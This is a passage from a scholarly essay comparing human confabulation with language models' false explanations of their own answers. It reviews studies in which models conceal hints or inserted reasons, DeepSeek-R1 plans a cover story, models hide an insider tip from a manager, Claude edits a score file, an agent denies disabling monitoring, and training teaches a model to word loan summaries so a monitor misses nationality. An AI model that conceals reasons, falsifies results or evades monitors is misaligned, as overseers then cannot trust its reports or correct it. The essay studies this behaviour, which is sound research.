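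Clinical cases also show the limits of the view. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome usually cannot live up to their explanations, and because they lack insight into their amnesia, they do not keep a diary or ask others to help them remember. Strijbos and de Bruin see this inability as part of what makes such confabulation pathological. This helps describe what the patients have lost, but it does not explain why a patient gives a particular false answer. A related paper, *Does confabulation pose a threat to first person authority*, argues that people can keep first person authority even if they cannot tell from the inside when they are confabulating, but that a systematic failure to match their actions to their words does threaten it.

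### Epistemic innocence

Philosophers have also asked whether confabulation can do people any good. A false or ill-grounded belief is *epistemically innocent* if it gives the person a significant knowledge-related benefit they could not otherwise have had. *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2018) applies this idea to patients with memory problems. Bortolotti applies similar reasoning to everyday explanations, arguing that people who are unaware of what influenced them usually cannot give a better explanation or admit their ignorance. Confabulating helps them see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents.

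To be epistemically innocent, a comforting belief must also help the person gain or keep knowledge, for example by keeping them in conversation with people who could correct them. Stammers describes a brain-injured patient, "OP", who told elaborate stories about family holidays that could not have happened. The stories supported her at a time when her family had reduced contact, but that support alone would not make them epistemically innocent. Stammers proposes research into whether meaningful stories help people retain experiences that would otherwise seem unconnected. If they do, that would be evidence of the benefit to knowledge that epistemic innocence requires.

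Bortolotti discusses a case raised by the philosopher Elly Vintiadis, in which a victim of domestic violence tells herself that her partner did not mean to push her. The excuse preserves her sense of control, and because she thinks nothing is wrong, she may tell other people, who can then challenge her interpretation. By this reasoning, her excuse also seems epistemically innocent. The word "innocent" can be misleading here, because the term describes a benefit to knowledge and does not weigh it against other harms. One could accept that the excuse is epistemically innocent and still think the belief is dangerous.

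Epistemic innocence is also different from innocence of deceit. Only a belief can be epistemically innocent, so an investigator must first establish that the speaker believes her explanation. Showing that she would benefit from believing it is not enough. An explanation can also be sincere without being epistemically innocent. For example, a manager may believe a flattering story about his hiring, but if he could discover his bias by reading his own hiring records, he has a better route to knowledge than believing that story.

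### From "sometimes" to "usually"

Even if Carruthers's theory were correct, it would not support the step some researchers have taken from showing that people confabulate to suggesting that they do so most of the time. People interpret their friends' behaviour every day and often get it right, so they could often be right when they interpret themselves too. On Carruthers's view, as Strijbos and de Bruin explain, confabulation is self-interpretation that has gone wrong.

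True and false explanations sound alike. Johansson and colleagues used a computer to compare the word frequencies and meanings in what people said about swapped and unswapped choices, and found very few differences. Neither this result nor the raters' similar scores in the card trick shows how many explanations are false.

To estimate how often people misexplain their choices in ordinary life, one would also need to know how often hidden influences determine those choices. In a hypothetical case where people misexplain 90% of the choices determined by hidden influences and none of the others, 9% of their explanations would be false if hidden influences determined one choice in ten, and 72% if they determined eight in ten. The laboratory results are compatible with both rates.

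Direct measurements suggest that "usually" is wrong for at least some kinds of choice. Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people in total, and those who chose between homes or films were often very accurate about which features had mattered to them. They weren't just accurate about which features they had ignored, since the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.80 for homes and 0.51 for films when the researchers left out features that people had given almost no weight. But Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the controlled settings and kinds of choice they tested.

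Parents choosing schools scored lower in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. In two studies, the importance parents said they gave to seven school features correlated only 0.40 and 0.39, on average, with the weights researchers inferred from their choices. These figures are not directly comparable with those for homes and films, because each correlation was calculated across parents, one feature at a time. A parent could rank her own priorities correctly but use the rating scale more generously than other parents, which would lower the correlation. In one of the studies, the researchers also calculated that 16% of 2,828 choices would have been different if parents had followed their stated weights, so even these parents' stated priorities matched most of their choices.

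## Language models whose explanations do not match their computation

Researchers can test a language model in ways that no psychologist could test a person. They can ask it the same question twice with one sentence changed, record the numbers it computes while answering, and alter some of them to see whether the answer changes. They can also insert a sentence into its reasoning and let it continue as though it had written the sentence itself. These methods often make it easier to show that a model's explanation is false than that a person's is, but they are less good at showing why it is false.

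A model can explain its answer before giving it, in a chain of thought, or afterward, in reply to a question such as "How did you get that?" Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought separate from the answer, and users may see only the answer.

When a language model's explanation does not match its computation, the model may be confabulating or concealing its real reason. A third possibility is *trained omission*, in which training rewarded answers that leave out certain reasons, so the model omits them regardless of who is reading. Strictly, confabulation requires a belief, and researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model believes what it writes. They can still test whether the real reason was available to the model and whether the omission depends on the reader.

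### A sum done one way and explained another

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

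Schools teach this method, and someone who had never looked inside the model would probably have guessed that the model used it. Nisbett and Wilson's observers likewise gave the same wrong explanations as the participants. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. It learned to add through a training process that adjusted its internal numbers until its answers were right, and nothing in that process made its explanation match its computation.

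Barez and colleagues class this kind of explanation as incomplete, calling it "lossy, not false". That seems too generous here because the reply, besides leaving out the estimate, mentions carrying a 1, which was not a step in the traced routes.

One weakness of the tracing, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that it relies on a more readable substitute, which researchers train to imitate the original model. The best check is to alter the original model and see whether its output changes as the tracing predicts. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

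Confabulation is the most natural reading of the addition case, since the model had no obvious reason to hide how it adds. But the experiment did not test whether the model could have reported the two routes. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a method the user could follow, just as a shopper may hear "Why that pair?" as a request for a justification.

The same group found a case that looks less innocent. The model was asked to multiply a cosine it could not compute by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated this. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit it. In Norton and colleagues' hiring studies, people similarly gave more weight to whichever qualification favored their preferred candidate. The user's suggestion clearly shaped the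 model's reasoning, but the tracing does not show whether the model could have reported this influence.

### What a model can put into words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for finding which internal states a model can report. The researchers looked for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to use a particular word later, even if it is not about to write it. They then asked Claude to silently think of a sport and then name it. The "soccer" pattern was active just before Claude answered "soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the "rugby" pattern, Claude answered "rugby".

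The model's ability to report these patterns is unsurprising, because the researchers searched for patterns that influence words. Its ability to use the same fact without going through these patterns is more informative. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

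So the information that the passage was in Spanish guided Claude's writing through a route that its answer about the language did not use. This is a little like the split-brain patient P.S. and the snow scene. The reportable patterns account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, so there could be many influences that the model cannot easily describe.

Researchers could use this method to test the addition case. If swapping the reportable patterns changed the model's explanation of its method but not how it added, that would be good evidence that the explanation was produced without access to the routes the model actually used.

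### Swapped preferences in people and models

AI companies often train models on people's judgments about which of two replies is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people making these judgments would notice if someone reversed them. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with one reply labeled as their choice and were asked to explain why it was better. Each participant was shown the reply they had rejected four times.

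Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant chose a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

As in the earlier choice-blindness studies, some participants who did not report a swap had noticed it. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Nine people described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards despite reporting no swaps during the task. Some justifications also fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, which suggests that the person remembered a real reason. Wu argues that this does not matter for training, because companies collect only the choice, not unspoken doubts. That is right about training, but the 91% of swaps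 that went unreported still cannot be used to estimate how often people confabulated.

Wu then tried a similar trick on fifteen models from eight providers, using 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose the better reply and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly congratulated the model on preferring the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant" after the false statement.

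The models could draw on their first answer because it was still in the conversation, whereas a participant in the card trick cannot look back to see which face they pointed to. Wu therefore ran another version in which each model's first answer was only a label, such as "A", with no reasoning. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still objected almost every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

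Wu concludes that some models had been objecting because the new message clashed with their earlier wording, not because they were tracking their own choices. This is plausible, but the label was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 had all the information it needed to object. It may have failed to use the label, or it may have gone along with the user.

In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Changing one's mind is different from accepting a false account of what one chose, and most of these models rejected the false account when nobody pressed them. Still, a model that agrees this readily might accept a swap for much the same reason a polite participant does.

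Wu also found that models accepted the false statement more often when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had chosen the reply that human raters rejected, and a model could strongly prefer a reply that people dislike.

The experiment shows that the second explanation cannot be a true account of the first choice. It does not rule out that the model was knowingly playing along, or that training had taught it to agree with users. The fifteen models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so the acceptance rates may not apply to newer models.

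### A secret choice that never existed

In choice-blindness experiments, people really have made a choice before the experimenter swaps it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found that models will also report choices they never made. The experiment used two more recent models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and worked as follows:

1. The model sees ten numbered options. The instructions tell it to choose one secretly and to reply only "DONE".
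2. The experimenter's program fills in the reply "DONE", followed by a few fixed questions and answers.
3. The program asks which option the model chose, and measures how likely it is to give each of the ten answers.

A language model scores every possible next word, and a random draw then usually picks one, favoring those with higher scores. Every run of a given game contained the same text up to the final question, so the model was in the same state each time. If one run then produces "3" and another produces "7", the difference must have arisen after the question, so neither answer can be a report of a choice the model had already made.

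If a model's state had contained one fixed choice that was the same in every run, nearly all the probability should have gone to a single option, but it was spread across the ten. When Shkolnikov instead told the models in advance that their secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. The models could therefore retain a secret choice when they had one.

After a random draw had determined their answer and the answer had become part of the conversation, the models also made up reasons for choosing it. When Shkolnikov had supplied both a choice and a reason at the start, the models repeated the supplied reason.

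This rules out the possibility that the models were hiding which option they had really chosen, but they may still have known that they had made no choice. They were told to answer the question with only a number and to begin their reason with "I chose index", so a model that followed the instructions could not say that it hadn't chosen anything. These instructions assumed that a choice had been made, and Gazzaniga's question to P.S. rested on a similar assumption. A model might also treat the exchange as a game in which it may name any number. The test would be more informative if it offered "I had not chosen one" as an answer.

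The result is compatible with the "soccer" pattern that Anthropic found in Claude before Claude named a sport. Claude may settle on the same sport every time, or the pattern may appear only when Claude is about to answer. Shkolnikov argues that a later report does not by itself show that there was an earlier choice.

Random draws also make it risky to judge a model by a single reply, because a reader could mistake a false answer picked by chance for a lie. Shkolnikov gave models an equipment log and asked simple yes-or-no questions about it. The models usually gave the true answer a higher score, but the draw sometimes picked the false one. Where the settings allowed a false answer at all, about one reply in five was false.

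### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers can ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Both models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a visual pattern in the examples, while others gave the model information it should not have had.

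The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that relied on consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by hints that gave someone's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

These percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In a comparison cited by Young, three methods applied to the same 10,276 replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that gave someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more often than chance would predict. Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, warn that hint tests can overstate how often reasoning is misleading.

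In a study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This makes it harder to assume that models hide whatever would reflect badly on them. The model may have mentioned the harmful hints because they conflicted with its own reasoning, and had less reason to comment on hints that agreed with it.

A model may leave a hint out of its chain of thought for any of three reasons. The hint may have influenced the answer through a process that the model could not report. The model may have omitted the hint to appear more competent. Or its training may have favoured reasoning that reads like a worked solution, which would not normally mention that a professor had suggested the answer.

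### Reasons that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) narrowed down the possibilities by examining the reasoning and the final answer separately. The study took 10,506 replies in which the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint and searched them for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
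| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of these replies, the model had just written about the hint, so lack of access is a poor explanation for why the answer doesn't mention it. The models differ from the stocking shoppers in this respect.

The models differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a misleading hint 819 times. Its reasoning contained at least one of the words in 93% of those cases, but its answers never did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases. The results also varied with the type of hint. Models that followed a professor's suggestion mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint was information they should not have had, such as a leaked answer, 62.7% of the replies mentioned it only in the reasoning.

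The last comparison suggests embarrassment but does not establish it. The search words included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a chain of thought for other reasons. A model may also mention a hint only to dismiss it, or without recognising its influence. The final answers were much shorter than the reasoning, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences there. Leaving a hint out of those answers is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than denying its influence when asked.

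In *Lie to Me*, Young described models as recognising the hints' influence and then suppressing it. The second paper suggests instead that the gap is a by-product of training. If developers reward only correct answers, a model may learn to keep the hint in its reasoning, where it is useful, and leave it out of the answer, where it might look suspicious. Neither study trained a model to test this.

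Other researchers have found that training can change what a model discloses. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which models trained while their chain of thought was monitored could write harmless-looking reasoning and still behave harmfully.

This is evidence that training can make what a model writes differ from what it does. It does not settle whether the models learned to leave out anything that looked bad, whoever was reading (trained omission), or to hide it from the monitor in particular (concealment).

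Even without such monitoring, training can encourage a model to use a shortcut without encouraging it to mention the shortcut. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that made them rely more on hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Reasons that researchers wrote into the reasoning

Hao and colleagues chose requests for lists in which models almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a reason for leaving him out into the model's private reasoning and let the model continue. In one version the reason was mild, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. In the other it was an outburst of hatred for all humans. They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

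They tested three reasoning models on 50 such requests, with 100 attempts at each. The table gives the average results.

| Model | Lists with the usual item, nothing inserted | Lists with it after a hateful reason | Lists with it after a mild reason | Replies disclosing the hateful reason | Replies disclosing the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
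| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons clearly affected the lists. But when asked about the omission, the models usually gave a different, more respectable explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. As in the split-brain experiments, the researchers supplied the true cause and were then given a false one.

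The disclosure rates for mild reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 lists with an inserted reason, but some of those lists still contained the usual item, so there was no omission to explain. If none of these cases counted as disclosure, excluding them would raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for mild reasons from 35% to about 63%. Its rate for hateful reasons would rise only from 5% to 7%, so the models would still rarely disclose those.

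Qwen3-235B provides the clearest evidence against inability as the explanation for undisclosed reasons. It disclosed the mild reason 70.9% of the time, so it could often report text that the researchers had put in its reasoning. It disclosed the hateful reason only 17.9% of the time, although that reason was in the same place and affected the lists about as much. The difference must come from what the reason said. Developers train models not to produce hateful statements, so trained omission could explain the difference as well as concealment could.

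Concealment is explicit in some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When asked about Einstein, it wrote that it had left him out because it resented humanity, and added, "I can't reveal that irrational bias." It then planned an academic-sounding excuse and concluded that "the user must never know". As written, this reasoning meets every condition for concealment, since it includes the real reason, a decision to withhold it, and the aim of keeping the user from learning it.

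This shows that a model can produce a plan to conceal, but it is weak evidence of how often models do so unprompted. Hao and colleagues chose two conversations to illustrate the point, and in both they had told the model that its reasoning was private. They had also written the hatred into it in the first person, as "my own decision". A model that continues text in a consistent style might go on writing as a villain, and villains usually keep their plans secret. In the second conversation, the model gave an equally misleading explanation, but in its reasoning it called the omission a deliberately provocative choice and made no plan to hide the hatred.

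Hao and colleagues also looked for signs of dishonesty inside Qwen3-8B by comparing its activity during the explanations with directions that other research had linked to flattery, evil and dishonesty. The strongest match was with flattery, where the highest correlation across 50 requests was 0.56, compared with 0.41 for dishonesty. Because these are maximums, they overstate the typical match. To link them to hiding a reason, we would also need to know whether the match was weaker when the model disclosed the reason.

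### Whether the omission depends on the reader

Someone who conceals a reason has no cause to hide it from a person who already knows it, but a trained habit of leaving things out may persist even then. Shkolnikov used this difference to test Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

The models played Alpha, an automated trader that had received a confidential tip about a merger and bought shares. Their instructions said either that Alpha's manager, Amy, already knew about the tip or that she knew only what Alpha reported. Amy then asked whether Alpha had received private information before the announcement. Alpha's answer did not affect its profits.

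When Amy did not already know, preference for the false answer was on average 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The increases were much larger when the honest answer was "yes" (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than when it was "no" (8 points and 1 point). A follow-up experiment on the exact wording of what Amy knew was inconclusive.

A fixed habit of never mentioning private tips would not produce this pattern, so the result counts against the simplest form of trained omission. It also counts against the model being unable to report the tip, because the tip was in its input and it admitted it more often when Amy knew. But training could have taught a more flexible habit. People in stories and business emails hide things from those who don't know about them, and a model trained on such text may do the same.

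Shkolnikov does not claim that the models had a deceptive goal of their own, because the instructions supplied the character and the situation. In another test, the instructions also gave Alpha a motive for hiding the tip. Telling the model to leave out the source then raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The motive alone had a much smaller effect than this explicit instruction.

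One result from Hao and colleagues fits the idea that a model's explanation depends on what the reader knows. DeepSeek-R1 told the user that it had followed their instruction when the hateful instruction was in the user's own message, but gave an unrelated excuse when it was in the hidden instructions or in the model's reasoning. However, the model could also hold the user responsible when the instruction was in the user's message, so the difference may not depend on what the user knew.

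Anthropic's method for finding reportable patterns can reveal reasons that models do not write down. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered a plan to shut it down and a secret it could use for blackmail. It never attempted blackmail, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers switched these patterns off, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was staged, which an explanation citing only its values would have left out.

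In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded the score. A pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false figures. Anthropic treats this and similar patterns as signs of the model's intentions. If the model later described the work as genuine, the pattern would make confabulation a less likely explanation, because the model could probably have reported something related to manipulation. But the pattern does not establish that the model was trying to mislead anyone, since a model that merely represented the edit as manipulative might have the same pattern.

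Šekrst and Geld raise this problem with a related tool, which translates a model's internal state into English sentences. A sentence can identify the state without correctly describing what the state does. For example, a state that the tool describes as "the model believes it is being tested" might respond only to the artificial style of test questions. If changing the state changed the model's behaviour, that would show that the state has an effect, but not that it is a belief.

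## Whether a model's false explanation should be presumed innocent

An investigator can often prove that a model's explanation is false without learning whether the model was concealing anything. She still has to decide what to write in her report, whether to investigate further, and whether people should keep using the model. Under the rule *innocent by default*, she would treat the false explanation as confabulation until she found evidence of concealment. Research on human confabulation suggests an argument for this rule.

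### The argument from human confabulation

1. People sometimes explain their own behaviour falsely without meaning to deceive anyone.
2. They do so because the true cause is not available to them, and they offer a plausible reason in its place.
3. Language models also give plausible explanations that do not match the computation behind their answers.
4. The true cause is not available to the models either.
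5. A model's false explanation is therefore probably confabulation.
6. Investigators should treat it as confabulation unless they find evidence of concealment.

Chacón Sartori directly compares models with patients who confabulate, and says that a model asked for an explanation returns probable text "without access to the causal mechanisms it purports to describe". But Chacón Sartori says only that models may produce something with the same structure as confabulation, and does not propose presuming them innocent.

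People could use the argument from human confabulation to support three conclusions: that a false explanation does not prove deception, that most false explanations by models are innocent, or that investigators should presume they are. A single honest false explanation is enough to show that falsehood does not prove deception. Showing that most are innocent requires counting how many are. Whether investigators should presume innocence also depends on the consequences of being wrong.

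### Why a false explanation does not prove deception

The human cases show that people can give false explanations without intending to deceive, and simple examples show the same for machines without relying on the analogy. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it trades on inside information and the other to decide whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time it will trade and not admit it. This looks like deceit, but the false report results from a coin toss and doesn't depend on the effect it would have on anyone.

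Even a deliberately wrong answer may not be an attempt to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test in which a user asks a question about viruses, says a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would not have revealed this. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably trying to refuse while obeying the instruction to answer with a letter.

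The words of an explanation also cannot show whether the model had access to the true cause. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had settled on a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the other did so in 6.4%. The text would be the same whether the computation that produced the explanation never used the information about the expert or used it without mentioning the expert.

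Eftekharizadeh then looked inside the models for signs that the explanation depended on which option the expert had named. Three methods each gave a promising result in the main set of three models but failed a stricter check. In the strongest case, the researcher found a pattern of activity that tracked the expert's option very closely, and altering it shifted the explanation. But altering a pattern found in the same way from scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the shift had nothing to do with the expert's option. The fourth model passed on one measure, but this result is hard to interpret because the alterations differed in size.

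Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access is "not established", because the models could have used the information by a route that these methods missed. This is equally a problem for anyone who reads the omissions as concealment and for the argument from human confabulation, which assumes in its fourth step that the true cause was unavailable.

### Whether most false explanations are innocent

The human experiments cannot show that most of a model's false explanations are given without intent to deceive. They do not establish how often people confabulate, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to explain their behavior wrongly. Even a reliable rate for people would be weak evidence about a model.

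Direct counts are also hard to interpret. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) discuss the finding that models often leave out a hint that changed their answer. They say that nobody knows how often to expect this by chance. Researchers sometimes compare models with perfect behaviour, but random variation alone would make any model fall short of it.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as a new phrase without having worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers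 had been unknowingly prompting him.

A few striking transcripts in which a model seems to scheme are weak evidence, because they don't show what is typical. The same is true of striking examples of apparently honest error, such as the model that explained its addition by describing the method taught in schools.

If models generally had no access to their own states, the fourth step of the argument would at least make innocence likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence on such access as mixed. In a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a similar test for people. Song and colleagues found no self-knowledge advantage of this kind for grammar. A model's judgments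 about sentences matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Some apparent successes may not involve introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models seemed to report on their internal states, and found that the correct reports could be predicted from the input words alone. A model could therefore have produced them without using any information about its internal state.

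Models can also gain access to their own preferences during training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make decisions according to unstated preferences. With enough training, the models could also report those preferences accurately, without being trained to do so. The preferences had moved to earlier stages of the computation, where the models' existing mechanisms for putting things into words could perhaps reach them. If this happens outside such a restricted setting, a false explanation that was innocent in one version of a model might not be in the next.

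Most false explanations of routine tasks are plausibly innocent, because the models have no obvious reason to hide, for example, how they add numbers. But nobody has a count to support the same claim about false explanations in general.

### How evidence about models differs from evidence about people

In the human studies, the evidence that people were sincere was that they had no motive to mislead, were surprised when they learned the truth, or stuck to their story even when it put them at a disadvantage. It is hard to find an equivalent for any of these in a language model.

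An observer can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does, because the observer can safely assume that it wants food and wants to avoid danger. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have no comparable list of motives for language models, and disagree about whether models have drives at all. Shoppers plainly gained little by misleading an interviewer about stockings, but nobody can say as confidently that a model had nothing to gain from a false explanation.

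Surprise is no more helpful, since a model can write that it is surprised whenever that would fit the conversation. A better substitute for a debriefing is to show the model its own work in a new conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tried this with answers that reached a conclusion through a blatantly illogical step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found such a step in all 13 of its answers that a person had confirmed were illogical, and the researchers took this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are making such errors. But the model also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers. Someone who spots a mistake on rereading also may not have noticed it while writing, just as people in Tübingen may have worked out some of the photograph swaps only afterwards.

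Some paralysed patients kept choosing a two-handed task even though it lost them a reward. To test whether stakes matter to a model, Shkolnikov told two models that the trader they were playing was fictional and that the experiment would score their own performance separately. The models' preference for concealing the trader's inside tip depended more on their own score than on the trader's gains. For Gemma, the score shifted the preference by about 6 percentage points and the gains by about 1; for Qwen, the shifts were about 11 and 3. This exploratory comparison suggests that models respond to stated stakes, but the score was only another sentence in the instructions, so losing it may not have been a real loss to the models.

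With people, the most convincing evidence of deceit comes from actions that contradict their words. A chatbot produces only words, so if it contradicts itself there may be no way to tell which statement reflects a belief. An *agent*, a model that can operate software, leaves a record of what it did, which can prove a denial false without showing why the agent made it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had falsely denied removing a monitoring tool. The company said that the behaviour might be "benign" but that it had no satisfying explanation for it.

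Models also differ from people in how they learn to explain themselves. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a model summarised loan applications and a second copy made the decision from the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language. People also learn which reasons others will accept, but training can directly change a model's weights according to how a judge scores each explanation.

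The model may have planned to get round the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow. They compare such cases to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

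If the summaries came from a habit, the model was innocent in the sense that it did not intend to mislead, but its training had still pushed its wording towards whatever the monitor would miss. A check may well expose an ordinary confabulation, but this kind of training selects for explanations that pass it.

Most of the people in these studies also explained a choice after making it, while a model writes its chain of thought before its answer. In experiments, inserting reasons into the chain of thought changed the answers, so a chain of thought can be part of what causes an answer. It is therefore more like thinking aloud than like a shopper's reply to an interviewer, and findings about explanations given afterwards may not apply to it.

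A chain of thought that looks honest is weak evidence of an honest answer. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models were more honest, on average, when they reasoned first. The researchers also had another model read the reasoning, cut off before it revealed a decision, and predict whether the answer would be honest or deceptive. It correctly classified about 97% of the reasoning that led to honesty but only about 53% of the reasoning that led to deception. Half of the sample was honest, so its predictions of honesty were wrong about a third of the time. Reasoning that openly states a plan to deceive is much more informative.

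Models are far easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can rerun a model many times with one detail changed, and the model retains nothing from earlier runs.

But changing the instructions can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. They found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise, and concluded that the instruction had probably changed its belief about its own identity. When they gave Gemini less plausible roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, it almost always dropped the role once they said it could stop. A researcher who compares two versions of a prompt therefore needs to check that they have not given the model different beliefs.

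A presumption is most useful when an investigator can't get more evidence. She may have to rely on one when a patient has since recovered or a shopper has gone home, but she can often run another test on a model.

### Whether "innocent" and "lying" apply to models

Summerfield and colleagues argue that an agent deceives someone only if it misleads them while privately having an accurate picture of the facts. If an experiment has not shown both, they advise caution in using words that attribute beliefs and intentions to a model. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The audience cannot tell from the performance what the actor believes or how he behaves at home.

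This is a good reason not to call a model a liar for giving a false explanation, and an equally good reason not to call the explanation a confabulation, because both labels attribute a belief to the model. The argument therefore supports withholding a verdict rather than presuming innocence.

Smith and colleagues are more willing to talk about beliefs. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. For example, if a programmer says that Gemini "thinks" she is using a different tool, and she gets better code after correcting the instructions, the attribution was useful. The method is harder to apply to a suspected lie, because an observer normally infers a person's beliefs from their actions and desires, but a model's desires are uncertain and its beliefs can change with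 the wording of a prompt.

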